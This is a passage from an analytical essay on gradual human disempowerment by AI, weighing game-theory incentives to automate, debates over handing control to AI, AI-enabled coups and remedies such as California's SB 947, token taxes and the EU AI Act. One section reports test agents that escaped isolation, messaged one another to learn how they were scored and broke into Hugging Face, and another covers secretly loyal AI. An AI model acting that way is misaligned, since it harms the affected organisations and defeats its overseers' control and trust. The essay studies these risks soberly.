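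Past warnings have had mixed results. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had agreed to cut production. There were few manufacturers, and they could develop substitutes. Warnings about carbon dioxide have been at least as clear, but the cuts have come much more slowly because they cost more. Aligned advisers might make agreements easier to design and monitor, but a company would still lose something by turning down an advantage.

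### Two hammer makers

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates gradual disempowerment with an imaginary hammer manufacturer. A technology company starts selling robots that make hammers faster than people do and AI agents that can run the business side. Suppose two hammer makers each have an AI system perfectly aligned with its owner. Each owner can keep human decision-makers or remove them. The numbers below measure everything an owner cares about, including profit and her ability to understand and redirect her company.

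| | **The rival keeps its people** | **The rival removes its people** |
|---|---|---|
| **An owner keeps her people** | She gets 10, the rival 10 | She gets 4, the rival 14 |
| **An owner removes her people** | She gets 14, the rival 4 | She gets 8, the rival 8 |

An owner who removes her people gets 14 instead of 10 if her rival keeps its people, and 8 instead of 4 if the rival removes them. Removal is better for her either way, and the same is true for her rival, so both do it and get 8 each, though they could have had 10 each by keeping their people. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither owner has made a mistake, and an honest adviser would have to tell each of them that removal is the better choice. More accurate forecasts wouldn't help, because both owners already know what will happen.

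A fine can change the choice. If a company pays a fine of *f* for removing its people, keeping them is better whatever the rival does when

14 − *f* < 10 and 8 − *f* < 4,

which are both true when *f* is greater than 4. With a fine of 5, an owner who removes her people gets 9 instead of 10, or 3 instead of 4. Both owners therefore keep their people, nobody pays the fine, and each gets 10.

The owners might not need a fine if they compete year after year. Suppose each promises to keep her people as long as the other does, and to remove them for good if she finds out the other has broken the promise. An owner who breaks it gets 14 a year until her rival notices and 8 a year afterwards. If she values each year at 90% of the year before, she ends up worse off by cheating if her rival notices within three years, but better off if it takes four. Aligned AI could help by detecting removal sooner.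 It would help less with a new company that never employed human decision-makers and never promised anything, and a market with hundreds of firms will usually include one.

So a government has to impose the fine, and it matters whom that government answers to. Suppose the 10 points each owner gets when both keep their people consist of 7 points of profit and 3 for the value she places on control over her company. The two companies then make a total profit of 14 if both keep their people and 16 if both remove them. A government funded by taxes on profits would therefore collect more without the fine.

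These owners would still lobby for a fine, because they prefer 10 to 8. But an owner who valued control at less than 1 would be better off with everyone automated, and investors who hold a small part of a thousand companies may well value it that little. The less owners value control, the larger the fine has to be, since it must exceed 7 minus that value. The people who most want the fine might then be employees, customers and neighbours, who don't appear in the table. They can get it only from a government that needs their votes, work or cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this dependence. Governments may also face the same kind of choice as the owners, if a country that fines automated companies loses them to one that doesn't.

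Inspectors would have to check whether a manager makes decisions or only signs off on an AI system's decisions. Telling the difference is hard even in a permit office with only one official left.

### If removing people is a mistake

The problem results from the numbers in the table, which there are reasons to doubt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to reorganise before they can benefit from it. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. They also doubt that companies gain by deploying AI they control badly. For example, in self-driving cars, Waymo has outlasted less cautious competitors such as Uber and Cruise.

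In the hammer game, this would mean that an owner who removes her people gets less than 14. If she loses 5 to mistakes that nobody catches, she gets 9, and she is better off keeping her people even without a fine. Many offices are probably in this position today.

But this protection depends on the system making mistakes. As it becomes more reliable and follows its owner's wishes more closely, she has less reason to pay anyone to watch it. Once unsupervised mistakes cost less than 4, removal is again the better choice. Progress on alignment could therefore remove one reason people keep their jobs, so solving the problem of mechanisms might not solve the problem of functions. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that situations will keep arising that no system has been trained for. If so, some supervision will always be worth paying for, though it may need far fewer people.

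Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, accepts more of the argument but rejects its conclusion. On 22 October 2026 he gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the "silent consensus" in his industry, the belief that machines will inevitably take over running companies and governments. In the version published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any competitor that still relies on people. Its managers and owners would give up control because they only slowed the company down. Ball thinks this could happen even after extraordinary progress on alignment, because it doesn't require any AI to rebel or any owner to want it. OpenAI also published the essay on its website as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own.

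Ball thinks that believers in this consensus have overestimated the speed of displacement. He said that if they had heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more joblessness than there is (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). That is a fair criticism of their forecasts, but a healthy labour market doesn't show who makes the decisions, or what would happen after much more automation.

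Some critics say that people never controlled the world. A majority of voters in a democracy can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off, let alone quickly. Ball agrees that nobody steers the world as a whole, but answers that people together are still its main actors, and that no other species seriously competes with them for resources. This seems right, and it describes what people could lose better than "control" does.

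Ball's main reason for keeping people in charge is moral. He argues that people built civilisation, and that a citizen doesn't lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgment, so she shouldn't lose it to a cleverer machine either. Even if he is right, a hammer maker who agrees with him could still remove her managers because her rival is about to do the same. Ball seems aware of this problem. He admits that it is hard to describe how people would stay in control, and told his audience that if autonomous companies begin to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window."

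### Conflict and resistance

The owners in the game respond only to each other. Their staff don't strike, their customers don't boycott them, and nobody destroys the robot factory. Jedlička considers such omissions the main fault of gradual scenarios. He cites the military historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People therefore choose twice, when they invent something and when they adopt it. Jedlička lists several processes that could change the course of AI: movements and countermovements, people resisting when they feel that someone is taking away their freedom, and countries adopting AI at different speeds under different regimes.

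The differences between countries may be the most important of these. If some countries kept people working in their offices and companies, they would preserve skills that others had lost, and could help them recover. They would also show whether keeping people in these jobs meant giving up as much as many had feared. But a country that adopted AI slowly might lose trade or territory to one that adopted it quickly, which would reinforce those fears.

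Jedlička's own history supports both sides. He describes how weapons went from muskets to nuclear bombs in about a century, and how politicians and the public came to see scientists as the people who made modern war possible. Society did respond to the technology, as he says, but the response sped up its development, because the success of the Manhattan Project led governments to spend much more on military research. People can go through Roland's door because they are afraid that somebody else will go first. The same fear drives the owners in the game, and they can act on it and still have a free choice.

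Jedlička also calls gradual scenarios technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat technology as developing by its own logic while society has to follow. That doesn't fit *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, where Kulveit attacked a blog post by the company Mechanize for the same attitude. He accepted that humanity isn't a very coordinated agent now, but argued that it could become one and deliberately choose which technologies to develop. The forecast in the 2025 paper is better read as what happens if people fail to coordinate. Jedlička is right that the paper doesn't describe how they might try, and organised resistance is one of the few things that could produce the fine in the hammer game.

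Both sides of a conflict could use aligned AI. A union could use it to plan a strike, and the employer could use it to work out how to operate without the strikers. Which side gains depends on who has more computing power and on whether the employer still needs human workers.

### Whose intent counts

In the examples so far, each AI system has one owner who knows what she wants, but most real principals are organisations. In a hammer company, the chief executive may want growth, the shareholders dividends, and the staff secure jobs. Some of the shareholders are pension funds whose members live next to the factory. A system that does what the company wants is therefore one that follows whoever is entitled to instruct it, and somebody has to decide who that is.

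People inside organisations now reduce this problem by acting on aims the organisation doesn't have. For example, an engineer may insist on a guard for a machine although nobody in management asked for one. An AI system aligned with the organisation would pursue only the organisation's aims, unless its makers added others. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up to the 2025 paper, was sceptical of the scenario but agreed that goals fitted to an institution are "pretty obviously misaligned from overall human flourishing".

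A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how this can happen in a ministry. In Persuasion's interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball describes a June 2024 contract that let the department use Claude for classified work, including intelligence analysis and combat operations. The contract restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. The department expanded the contract in July 2025 with basically the same restrictions, but that autumn a new official decided these were too onerous. In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic gave way on some limits but not on those two. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms that a foreign state effectively controls, such as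 Huawei.

The department and Anthropic both wanted a system that does what its principal intends, but they disagreed about who the principal was. If Claude follows the department, it helps with surveillance when an official asks, and if it follows Anthropic, a private company decides what the army may do. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel thought the department could reasonably have refused the contract, since an army can't depend on technology that a supplier can shut off. He objected to its trying to destroy the company. He expects AI systems to make up 99% of the workforce in the army, the government and private business within twenty years, and he asks who they will be accountable to.

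Citizens were not a party to the contract. They could influence it through elections, Congress or the courts, but these are slow, and the department could partly avoid them by buying from another supplier. A system that followed the law even against its buyer's wishes would protect citizens better than one that obeyed an official, but it would be less intent-aligned with the buyer. Anyone who says that alignment would be enough needs to specify whether they mean obeying the buyer or following the law.

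### Power in the hands of a few

Greenblatt and Roger both worried about people using AI to seize or concentrate power, and thought this more likely than a world in which nobody has power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, describes two ways this could happen besides a head of state demanding obedient military AI. Someone involved in building AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on when they help build the next generation. Or a small group could have much more capable AI than anyone else and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers.

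Only the secret loyalty case requires a system that deceives the people it appears to work for. In the other cases, the system helps with a coup because its principal wants one. Better intent alignment would make those coups more reliable, because the leader would no longer need to worry that his soldiers might refuse on moral grounds.

This is a serious rival to the 2025 paper's forecast, and in some ways it is easier to believe. It requires only a few ambitious people, who have been common throughout history, and it would explain where the shareholders' money went, which was Roger's question. Investigators can also look for a coup because particular people carry it out at a particular time, which isn't true of gradual disempowerment. But the rival forecast gives little support to the view that aligning every system would be enough. Greenblatt and Roger deny that AI systems would end up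 with the power, but most people could still lose theirs. If ten people ruled the world with perfectly obedient machines, everyone else would have lost both explicit and implicit influence.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion estimated about a 40% chance of either something like gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. He gave about a 10% chance of a takeover by scheming AI after safety measures. These are one person's guesses. The 40% figure combines two outcomes, so it doesn't indicate which is likelier, though it suggests that someone can take both seriously without deciding between them.

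The two could also happen in sequence. A ruling group that had dismissed its experts might come to depend on its machines, as Kaczynski's elite would. Roger would answer that aligned machines would keep serving the group, and he is probably right if the group knew what it wanted. Attempts to prevent disempowerment might also concentrate power. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of Ball's lecture, says that his remedies included limiting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The Salient objects that this would leave people choosing between rule by AI and rule by the companies that make it.

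### Handing over control on purpose

Some people think that handing control to good AI systems could be acceptable, or even the best outcome available. By late 2026 this view was called handoverism and had many opponents. Zhou (2026), a critic of the view, reports in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* that Scott Alexander had defended a version of it. Alexander wrote that if an AI had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should just ask it to "arrange the universe as you see fit."

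It is hard to refute the claim that handing control to a perfectly benevolent and intelligent AI would go well, because such an AI would know how much people mind losing control and could give some of it back. But such an AI would be hard to build. The principal of an intent-aligned system can correct it, whereas a system that arranges the universe as it sees fit needs good values of its own, and nobody could correct them afterwards if they were slightly wrong. People would also have to judge those values before handing over control, by examining a mind far cleverer than their own. A trial period would be safer, provided that people kept the skills to take control back.

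Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, reached a similar conclusion without assuming benevolence. He argued in a forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues that a peaceful loss of relative power could be good from an impartial point of view. Like Millidge, he compared people to the landed aristocracy, but he stressed that most other people gained from its decline. He argued that AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, and that if so, their interests should count too. In his view, people could live off their property, as pensioners do, and the law would protect them from stronger AI systems just as it now protects each person from the combined strength of everyone else.

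Other participants asked what people would have to sell, and whether chimpanzees could have used a legal system to keep human beings out of their forests. Barnett's comparison with today's law has a weakness. Any one person is weaker than everyone else combined, but the others also want a law against theft because any of them could be the next victim. AI systems might want such a law among themselves and still leave people out of it, as slave-owning societies enforced contracts between free men. His moral argument is stronger. If AI systems can flourish or suffer, a future in which people share power with them isn't obviously worse than one in which people keep all of it. That would be a reason to give AI systems some protection, but not to let people lose theirs by accident.

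Researchers at the leading companies disagree about whether they are heading towards a handover to AI. Zvi writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the silent consensus. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, also wants people to stay in control, and proposes using aligned AI systems to monitor others and to stay ahead of misaligned ones. Zvi thinks that even this would need a limit on how fast AI progresses, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. He thinks the companies don't want a handover but have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. An OpenAI employee known as roon, however, says that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to the technology, whatever their original goals, because those that do so succeed.

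Barak tries to solve both problems at once with monitors meant to keep the systems in line so that people can go on making the decisions. His plan would stop an AI system from taking decisions away from people, but an owner who preferred 14 to 10 could still give them up.

### Failures while people still held their posts

Events in 2026 also showed the opposite case, where a safety mechanism fails even though no institution has handed a function over to AI. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson's report on Ball's lecture. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages. Their main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also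 broken into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

Nobody had put an AI system in charge of Hugging Face's security or of deciding whether to attack it. People designed the test, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face had engineers who understood their own systems. OpenAI had delegated the running of the test to software and wasn't watching it closely enough, but people could take the work back, and they did so within days.

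Competent staff limited the damage but did not prevent it. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI did not work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then contained the agents and later paused some of its training for two weeks. Staff who could no longer read the logs would have taken longer to find the cause, but the agents would have got in either way.

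## What each concern asks of laws and institutions

The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped a test that was supposed to contain them. A law could require tighter confinement and staff who watch the logs. Neither would help the permit office where the software works and nobody can read a drawing any more. That office needs a reason to keep paying reviewers. Most proposed remedies address only one of these problems.

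| Remedy | Concern it addresses | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing, confinement, off switches and outside audits of models** | Mechanism only | A system can pass every test and still have taken over all the work |
| **Measures of human influence** | Functions only | They record who decides, whether or not the software is reliable |
| **Taxes on AI use** | Functions only | They raise money or make people cheaper by comparison, but don't make software safer |
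| **AI delegates that represent citizens** | Functions only | They could give people more say, though only if the delegates are intent-aligned |
| **Required human decisions** | Both | A reviewer who can judge the case keeps the function and may catch a fault |
| **Deliberate pauses for human judgement** | Both | They do the same within a single task |
| **Limits on AI ownership and legal personhood** | Both | They keep property with people and leave a runaway system less money to use |

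Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs a company, the more it gains by evading the rule, and a country that adopts such a rule alone may fall behind others. They also admit that nobody has a compelling picture of how highly capable AI could work inside a society's institutions while people keep real influence.

### Measuring who decides

Besides the labour share, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. For governments, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still follow it. Collecting these figures costs little compared with the other remedies. But a company that reports on itself can understate AI's role by having a manager sign each decision and counting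 it as made by a human.

California will soon collect something similar. From January 2027, an employer planning a mass layoff caused wholly or substantially by automation must state how many people it affects, their occupations and which job functions it is automating. The state will publish summaries, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. An employer could avoid these disclosures by blaming the layoff on weak sales. The notices also wouldn't cover cases like the permit office, where the city laid no one off but did not replace reviewers who retired.

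### Requiring a person to decide

A law can also reserve a decision for people. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", does this for firing and discipline from 1 July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker that this happened. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

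National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags a worker for chronic absence. A reviewer who sees in the worker's file that she is on protected leave has to discard the finding. Human review works well here because the file contains a fact that the software missed.

However, the law lets the reviewer corroborate the result with the same data the software used, so she could check the timecards, see the absences and agree. An earlier draft would have required her to investigate independently, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

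Employers may also avoid the review altogether. The law doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes, so an employer could claim that the software was only one factor. In a legal dispute the employer would have to prove this, but only after someone showed that the employer had used such a system. A worker who never received a notice may not know that the employer used any software.

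The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If regulators caught one violation in twenty, the expected penalty would be $25, less than the cost of an hour of most managers' time. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also ask a court for punitive damages, which might cost an employer far more, but the law lets only these officials enforce it, not the workers. Like the fine in the hammer makers' game, the rule changes behaviour only if breaking it costs more than it saves.

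SB 947 covers a small part of a manager's job. The version the governor vetoed in 2025 would have applied to almost all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and work assignments. Another California law, AB 1979, reserves a larger function for humans. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. An inspector would find it much harder to check that a doctor used her judgement than that she signed the record.

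### Whether approval involves judgement

Some of the clearest tests of how well people judge a machine's advice come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, but some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

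Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In a small study of radiologists, experience reduced this bias, but even the experts were wrong more often than right when the software misled them. Radiologists may take more care with real patients. On the other hand, they had only 50 images to read in the study, and an official who approves permits all day has more reason to hurry.

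People may also lose the skill they would need to disagree with an AI system. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared only colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

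These were experienced doctors, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the clinics performed far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, counting those with AI), so fatigue may explain the decline. The result justifies a better study. If it holds up, a law that relies on human reviewers would depend on a skill that they lose by using the software they review.

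In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty software look acceptable. He proposed that an agency be barred from using the software unless it first shows that its form of oversight works. An agency could show this by planting errors for staff to catch, but that would make adoption slower and more expensive, and the agency could cheat by planting errors that are easy to spot.

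McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the person overseeing AI needs a real job, and that oversight should cost a little at first and save a lot later. That may be true while the software makes expensive mistakes, but the savings shrink as the software improves.

### Pauses for human judgement

Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that technology companies want their products to be frictionless, but that "strategic friction can be good". She means keeping people involved at steps chosen in advance, where a pause draws their attention to something they might otherwise overlook. Both the companies that develop AI and the organisations that use it could add such steps. She argues that removing people worsens oversight and erodes the skills of those left to do it.

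An experiment gives her some support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice immediately with an explanation. They also disliked these designs the most, which suggests a company selling software would be tempted to leave them out.

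In a permit office, reviewers could write down their own verdict on one application in twenty before seeing the software's. In Denver, that would be about 50 applications a month, which at an hour each would take roughly a third of one reviewer's time. Staff would get some practice, and the office would have a record of how often they and the software disagree. But a few dozen applications a month wouldn't keep a whole department skilled, and a reviewer in a hurry could write "approve" every time. A company that did the same would also be paying for hours of work that its competitors save.

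### A tax on tokens

Taxes act directly on the incentive. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), researchers at Oxford, propose one in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and developers commonly charge for AI by the token. The tax would be a percentage of the bill, collected where the customer is rather than where the computers are, so even a country with no AI companies could collect it. At a 10% rate, a provider would owe $30 on a household's annual bill of $300, and would probably pass some of this on to the household.

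The main purpose is to replace revenue from taxing wages. Irwin and colleagues use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. With ε at 0.5, the tax can raise at most about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, and about 18% when capital receives 80%. Governments collect less than the maximum, but the drop shows why a treasury would look for something else to tax.

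The tax would do much less to keep people in their jobs, because it applies only to final consumption. Businesses that buy AI to produce something else would be exempt, so that the tax doesn't discourage investment. For example, a hammer maker who replaced her managers with AI would pay no tax on it. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which is meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but the exemption removes most of that effect.

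Extending the tax to businesses at 10% wouldn't help much either. If software checks a set of drawings for $20 of computing and a human reviewer charges $40, the tax raises the software's price to $22. The tax would have to be 100% to make the prices equal, and 300% if the price of computing then halved.

The tax would be hard to collect. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check how many tokens a developer reports. If that fails, the developer would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway taxes oil companies on a standard price. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its output. They concede that nobody has yet solved the problems with the first two methods, so for now every disputed bill would require an inspection, which developers resist because it exposes trade secrets.

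A developer can cheat on a token tax by splitting the same text into fewer tokens when it reports to the tax office, secretly using a cheaper model, or leaving out reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. A company can avoid the tax by running a free model on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies. The United States might also retaliate against countries that adopt the tax, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services.

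They prefer their tax to one on computing operations, because a developer that halved the operations needed for a task would also halve its bill under an operations tax. But their own tax is a percentage of the price, so its revenue would also fall if the developer passed its savings on to customers.

A tax on household purchases gives a government some reason to want households to have money. That reason is weaker if most of the money comes from the government. Kulveit and colleagues warn that spending the revenue on benefits could shift the burden from the economy to the state.

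### Ownership and representation

Under a ban on AI ownership, every bank account, share and contract would belong to a person or to an organisation that people control, so an AI system could earn money only for somebody else. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be human, so a company there could not do what Kazakhstan's state fund did and give an AI system a vote on its board.

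Such rules cause little disruption now because few AI systems have anything to own, but they are also easy to get around. A director can vote as her software recommends, and an owner can leave a company to its AI managers for decades. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that American law might even let software control a limited liability company with no human members. Closing that gap would help, but the rule can only determine who owns the company, not who runs it. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, as Matthew Barnett thinks they might, a permanent ban would also deny them a basic protection.

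Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that speak for people and can keep up with other AI systems. A resident's delegate might read every planning application in her district, warn her about the three that affect her street and draft an objection. Hardly anyone has time to do this now, so a delegate could give her more influence.

A resident would have to pay for the computing her AI delegate uses, and a property developer could afford a better delegate. If every resident sent in twenty objections, the city would use software to sort them, as the Scottish Government did with its consultation, so software would be processing objections written by other software. The delegate's supplier could also influence what it asks for. Even a faithful delegate could only argue on her behalf. It wouldn't give the city a reason to listen, as a reviewer's threat to resign once did. If she stopped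 reading what the delegate sends, she would have handed over another function to AI.

### The rules in December 2026

Several governments have adopted or proposed rules that use some of these remedies. Some of the rules regulate how an AI system behaves, and others regulate who holds a job.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 947** | Signed; applies from July 2027 | A function: firing and discipline |
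| **California's AB 1979** | Enacted in 2026 | A function: clinical judgement |
| **Human oversight under the EU AI Act** | Adopted; postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Mainly the mechanism |
| **The FRONTIER Act in Congress** | A bill that its co-author is rewriting | Mainly the mechanism |
| **The White House accord** | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | The mechanism |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are more demanding than California's rule about the reviewer, and they give organisations a reason to keep some skilled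 staff. But their purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a bank could still let software decide almost every loan if a competent person supervised it.

Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a company can't escape the Act's high-risk category merely by having a person formally make the final decision, according to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). The classification depends on how much the system actually influences the decision.

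The oversight duty has not yet taken effect. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit, policing and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) still gave these dates on 3 December. Systems in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. A company could therefore install a hiring system in November 2027 and run it for years without the required oversight. Public authorities are less able to do this, because separate terms apply to systems intended for them.

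The White House accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is entirely about mechanisms. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. The companies monitor what their models can do and whether the models break into other systems, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee makes sure any problems get fixed. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. It also has no legal force, though Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what courts and regulators expect of a careful company, including one that didn't sign.

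If every company kept all of these promises, there might be fewer attacks like the one on Hugging Face. But the promises would not limit how many managers a customer replaces with the models, and customers would probably be more willing to replace managers if the models were better tested.

Congress has not yet settled binding audit duties for large developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Her Republican co-author, Jay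 Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. California already requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and has created a register of AI auditors (ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026)).

One planned change to the bill comes closer to addressing the concern about functions. It would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An auditor might then find that people no longer lead most of a laboratory's research, even if every model had passed its safety tests. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear whether the laboratory would have to do anything except report this.
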